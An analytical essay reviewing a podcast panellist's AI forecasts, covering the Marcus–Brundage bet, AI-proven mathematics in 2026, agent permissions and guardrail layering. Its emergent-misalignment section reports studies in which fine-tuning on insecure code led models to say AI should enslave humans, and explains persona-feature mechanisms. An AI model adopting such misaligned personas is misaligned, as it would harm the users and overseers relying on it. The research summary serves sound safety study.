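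The tasks fall into three levels of difficulty:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- **The most able people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

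A panel of judges will decide. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, with a suggested limit of $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work per task, but ten entirely separate systems would not count.

In episode 36, Soule said she wouldn't take Brundage's side of the bet because "I don't think hallucinations are going to be solved." She argued that, even with reasoning, o1 was probably still a transformer trained on a vast amount of internet data and called many times. Without a change in the architecture or the data, she said, the problem would not go away "overnight". She and Hay both spoke as if the deadline were the end of 2025, but it was the end of 2027.

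Her one reason, hallucination, could be enough to decide the bet. Three of the tasks (the film summary, the biographies and the legal briefs) explicitly forbid made-up material, and Brundage loses if AI fails more than two. But the terms apply to AI systems, not just models, so a system that looks up every case before citing it could write a brief with no invented cases even if its model still hallucinates.

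The same distinction makes it hard to score her by a single hallucination rate for 2026. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions. If it guesses the other 30 and gets five right, it makes 25 false statements. If it declines to answer them, it makes none, even though its architecture is the same. Her explanation accounts for why errors persist, but it doesn't determine how many a user will see.

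The bet remains open, and no judges have ruled on it. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, an undated forecast by 54 people, gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote in September that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks and that machines still struggled not to make things up. But he is a party to the bet, and he wrote this before November's results in mathematics, which bear on the tasks about discoveries and proofs.

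Hay called the test "totally stupid" because he couldn't do the ten tasks himself. Soule defended it as a way to talk to people outside the industry. She had just spent the holidays with a relative who refers to "the AI machines", and she thought films and books made the technology's limits easier to explain.

### The Olympiad and the mathematics of 2026

Soule's worst forecast came in July 2025, after Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Hwang asked whether this was as big as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. In IBM's *AI Action Plan, ChatGPT agents and DeepMind at IMO*, Soule accepted the comparison but said AlphaGo had met a hard challenge without changing daily life soon afterwards. She expected no "tremendous real-world, tangible impact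 in the next couple of years" from the Olympiad results either. For mathematics she predicted "incremental change, though, and not a step change".

She was impressed by the speed. A year earlier, DeepMind's specialised system AlphaProof had taken days over some problems. Now, she said, the models could solve "all of them" within about four and a half hours for six questions, but both details are wrong. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Each problem is worth seven points, so that equals five full solutions, and the forecasting post *hurtling through 2026* notes that all the gold-medal models failed the sixth. Contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Her main point still holds, since the models did work within the human time limit.

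The step change came within 16 months. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The 167-year-old conjecture limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

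Four days later OpenAI released a preprint on another old question, how many multiplications it takes to multiply two matrices. For n-by-n matrices, the school method takes about n³. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had already described the company's faster method, which needs about n^(9/4). The November preprint, which comes with a partial machine-checked proof, sets out why no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the result contradicts a long-standing conjecture that the number of multiplications could fall almost to n². For n = 1,000, n³ is a billion and n^(9/4) is about 5.6 million. These formulas ignore constant factors, however, which can be so large that a method with a better exponent is slower at any practical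 size.

The Olympiad panel had wondered how anyone would check mathematics at this level. Gabe Goodhart, who studied mathematics before moving to computing, thought people would come to trust models with a good record, much as they came to trust Wikipedia. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis didn't require that trust, because Alpöge released 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checkers. The proof is still hard to understand. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages.

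Many others made the same mistake as Soule. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate for AI solving a problem of this rank was about 2054, and he himself gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Like many of them, she treated the Olympiad as a finished challenge when AI was still improving rapidly. The other half of her forecast has held up better, though her "couple of years" does not end until July 2027. Todd finds no large effect of AI on GDP or employment so far, and proofs about primes and matrices have yet to change much outside mathematics.

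## Agents and safety

After the Olympiad results, the episode 65 panel discussed ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had released that week. It gave ChatGPT its own browser so the model could carry out whole tasks for paying users. Soule agreed with Mihai Criveti, an IBM engineer who builds agent systems, that the underlying methods were not new. But she called the product "a tremendous leap forward" in how people use AI, according to IBM's transcript, because a user could start a task, close the laptop and come back when it was finished.

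She had not tried it and was going by OpenAI's demonstrations. The pattern that excited her was also not new. Five months earlier, on a panel with Soule, Maya Murad had described a coding agent that takes a bug report, works for an hour or two and returns a proposed fix.

### Permission and trust

Soule saw a conflict between OpenAI's promise that users could walk away and its assurance that the agent would ask permission before acting and leave them to enter their own passwords. She asked "how much can it do on its own" if she had to approve every step. An agent saves little time if the user has to approve each step, but letting it act without approval means trusting it with the user's accounts and money.

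Gabe Goodhart described himself as very trusting "as long as there are no stakes". He wouldn't mind his phone buzzing with a request for approval, since checking one takes a moment. That works if the requests are rare. An agent booking a trip might take 40 actions, of which only the two payments are hard to undo. Approving just those two takes a minute, but having to approve all 40 would defeat the purpose of using an agent. The software therefore has to recognise the risky actions, which is difficult because an ordinary-looking click can commit the user to something.

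Criveti wanted to put part of the control outside the agent. He treats agents as "insider threats", because a tool that acts on whatever text an agent sends it could delete a database. His open-source project, MCP Gateway, sits between agents and their tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is Anthropic's standard for connecting the two. A company can use the gateway to require a login, limit how often an agent calls a tool, and filter what passes in each direction. An agent without permission to delete records then can't delete them, whatever the model outputs. The gateway helps less when an agent misuses a permission it needs, for example by paying the wrong invoice.

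### Consumers first, or companies

Soule expected ChatGPT Agent to be an engaging consumer product but did not think it was ready for "any sort of enterprise deployment". Even giving it her login for the restaurant-booking site OpenTable raised a security question, since some restaurants take a non-refundable deposit. She thought OpenAI would find the agent's faults while people used it for itineraries and groceries, then bring it to businesses. She also wondered whether OpenAI's pursuit of AGI would let a rival with a clearer focus on businesses reach them first.

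Murad had proposed the opposite order a year earlier, in an episode transcribed in Learning Library's *Synthetic Data, AI Agents, Safety*. She suggested starting with low-risk internal back-end systems and exposing agents to customers later, as the safeguards improved.

Some businesses deployed agents before the security problems were solved. The description of IBM's episode *Agent control planes & OpenAI model solves Erdős* (2026) refers to companies "running hundreds of ungoverned agents" and calls monitoring, policy enforcement and kill switches non-negotiable. IBM sells software for managing agents, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

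### Layers of protection

In episode 36, Hwang suggested that guardrail models might be a stopgap until developers could make the main models safe without them. Soule replied that she didn't think "anyone can guarantee safety no matter what we release". She expected developers to train more safe behaviour into their models, but also wanted an independent check on the outputs. She called this a "yes, and" approach, according to IBM's transcript. Two months later she compared this approach to cybersecurity, where people have spent more than 50 years learning to use several defences at once.

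Granite Guardian is one such defence. An application can send Guardian a user's message before the main model answers, or a draft reply before the user sees it, along with the type of risk to look for. Guardian checks whether the text matches that risk, and the application then blocks the text or lets it through.

When IBM released a new version in February 2025, Soule said it had replaced models of 2 and 8 billion parameters with a 5-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that used only 800 million at a time. She seems to have described two models as one. IBM's model cards list a 5-billion-parameter model cut down from the older 8-billion one, and a separate mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion parameters, of which 800 million are active. Her point about speed applies best to the mixture-of-experts model, which uses about a tenth as many parameters per token as the old 8-billion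 one.

A guardrail adds more protection when it fails on different requests than the model does. If a model complies with one harmful request in 100 and the guardrail catches 90% of harmful replies, one request in 1,000 gets through, provided the two kinds of failure are unrelated. If the same wording gets past both, the guardrail adds almost nothing. Granite Guardian is itself a fine-tuned Granite model, so it may share some blind spots with the Granite models it protects. Guardrails also interrupt harmless conversations, and one that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will flag 10,000 in every million.

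According to IBM's transcript of episode 48, Kush Varshney gave another reason to keep guardrails separate from the main model, arguing that different applications need different rules. A pharmacist's assistant has to discuss drug doses that a homework helper should avoid, and a company can change a separate guardrail without retraining the main model. Varshney also wanted developers to filter the training data, train the model for safety and check its inputs and outputs, since none of these is perfect.

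When OpenAI was letting only safety and security researchers try o3, Chris Hay said that safety was "super important" but "I want the models quicker", and he asked developers not to "lobotomize" them. Later in the episode, while discussing governance, he said that even a tiny model with access to tools can quickly cause a lot of trouble. That risk applies to the small open models Soule recommends for agents, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the guardrail.

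### Emergent misalignment

Soule's most detailed comments on safety research came in episode 44. The panel discussed *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each, a user asked for ordinary help and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model sometimes gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, and about 6% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none.

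The key control used the same flawed code, but the user said it was for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the broad misalignment "largely disappears" in this version, although the text is nearly identical.

On the show, Kaoutar El Maghraoui misdescribed the study, as if training a model to write better code had also made it better at hacking. Soule described the control correctly and said the findings hadn't surprised her. In IBM's transcript, she explains that safety training shows a model many harmful requests paired with refusals. If fine-tuning teaches it to ignore refusals in one area, she said, "it's not a big stretch" that it would ignore them elsewhere. Training that only redefines what counts as helpful, as in the security-course version, does less damage.

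The second part of that explanation, about intent, fits the control well. The first part has several problems. The requests in the main experiment were innocent, so the model had little reason to refuse them. In the control, users openly asked for insecure code, yet the model stayed mostly aligned. Betley and colleagues also compared their model with a "jailbroken" one trained to comply with harmful requests. If overriding refusals caused the wider problem, the jailbroken model should have shown it most strongly. It did accept more harmful requests, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

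Later research made her account harder to defend. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in models that had never had safety training, and so had no trained refusals to override. The OpenAI team compared each model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks that activity into simpler patterns called features. Several features corresponded to a "misaligned persona", and one, a toxic persona, had the most control over the behaviour. Murad's guess on the show was closer to this finding. She had suggested that a small amount of bad data switches the model from a good character to a bad one, an idea known as the Waluigi effect.

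The persona-subspace study tested the idea by intervening directly. It located a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that misaligned behaviour in four unrelated subject areas had in common, and found that they existed before any fine-tuning. If h is the list of numbers that represents the activity at one point and the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one, the operation that removes them is:

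h′ = h − VVᵀh

Applying this throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Removing them only from the updates to the weights left the rate at 26.6%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that much of the cause is already in the model. The model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards.

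*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) partly supports Soule. The researchers examined four open-weight models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features linked to deception and manipulation, and weakened those linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Losing safety training therefore seems to be part of the process but not the whole cause. They traced the harmful features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did.

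### The future of fine-tuning

Soule concluded that "fine-tuning's life is limited". She expected developers to add new parameters for each customer, particularly in mixture-of-experts models, so that customisation would not overwrite the original safety training. She also said reinforcement learning was taking over ("now it's all RL").

A month earlier, Soule had predicted that businesses would run many small models fitted to particular tasks. Fine-tuning is one of the main ways to fit them, and developers still use it. In October 2025, Goodhart welcomed OpenAI's release of fine-tuned open-weight models that check text against a company's own policy. He first said that Granite Guardian could handle only a fixed set of policies, then thanked Soule for correcting him.

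Her proposed alternatives don't remove the danger either. Developers can already freeze a model's weights and train a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA. Betley and colleagues used it on their open-weight models, and misalignment still appeared, because the added weights change how the whole model behaves. Reserving separate experts might work better if the router used them only for the customer's task, but that needs testing. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning too. They also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment. Soule was right that fine-tuning is brittle, but so far the research supports monitoring and repairing fine-tuned models more than giving up fine-tuning.

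### Who should vouch for a model

The 2025 Halloween episode covered *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an essay arguing that insurance could make AI safer. Insurers would require standards, which would make audits possible, and the audits would reduce the risk and help set the price. IBM's *Anthropic’s TPU move and NVIDIA’s Starcloud* lists the panel and topics. The captions in Learning Library's *Halloween AI Roundup* again lack speaker names, but Soule's main turns are clear from the conversation.

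She doubted that outside insurers could judge the risk, because the technology is new, few people can audit it and most developers disclose too little. She thought developers were better placed to offer protection, and cited IBM, which covers customers against certain legal claims when they use Granite through its watsonx products. She also feared that insurance requirements would slow American companies while their Chinese competitors faced no such requirements.

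Her best argument was that most risk depends on how a model is used. The same model is far more dangerous recommending a medical treatment than drafting an advert, so she called a general insurance policy for a model "very naive". But a fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of customers on the same day, whatever they use it for. That is a bad risk for an insurer, which relies on most customers not claiming at once, and it could overwhelm a developer that had promised to cover all their losses. Hay thought trillion-dollar companies could afford their own losses, and mostly objected that insurance would bring in more lawyers. Goodhart was more sympathetic to certification, comparing it to the fire-safety label he looks for on a child's bed.

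Soule also discussed OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, in which the company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 560,000 of the 800 million users Hay mentioned. Soule credited OpenAI with consulting clinicians but doubted that it had the right incentives to fix the problem fully. She objected that it advertised a 65% fall in harmful responses without giving the starting rate. Such a fall would leave a rate of 17.5% if it started at 50%, but 0.35% if it started at 1%.

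She also worried that the safeguards in ChatGPT would not carry over to products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Near the end of the discussion, a speaker who is almost certainly Soule criticised OpenAI for sending distressed users to a safer model, which the speaker compared to putting them in "a padded room". She wanted safety designed into any AI companion from the start. This fits her case for layers, since a system that switches models only after it detects distress will fail whenever it misses the signs.

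Hwang noticed that the panel had just argued that developers would have to vouch for their own models, yet now didn't trust OpenAI to do so. Soule's support for outside certification offers a partial answer. She said that Granite was the first open model family developed under ISO 42001, and that Anthropic was the only other model developer she knew of with the certification. But the certification covers how a company manages AI, and doesn't show that a particular model will respond well to someone in crisis.

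### Loss of control

Soule mostly discusses dangers that a business or consumer could face now: stolen credentials, unwanted purchases, damaged safety training, copyright claims and harm to vulnerable users. In the Halloween episode she described herself as "not an AGI believer person" and said that insurance against superintelligence did not realistically reflect the near-term risks. In a June 2024 discussion of Ilya Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, a speaker who is probably Soule asked whether a closed, venture-funded company should be developing such technology at all. The speaker thought an academic consortium might have better priorities.

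No comment from Soule has turned up on whether a powerful AI system could escape human control, though the show has discussed the subject without her. IBM's *NVIDIA’s USD 100 billion investment and Google's AP2* lists Sandi Besen, Criveti and Goodhart as the panel that discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about AI takeover. *Explore every episode of the podcast Mixture of Experts* shows that she was also absent from the June 2024 discussion of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the approach of superintelligence. Her absence from those panels does not indicate her view of the risk.
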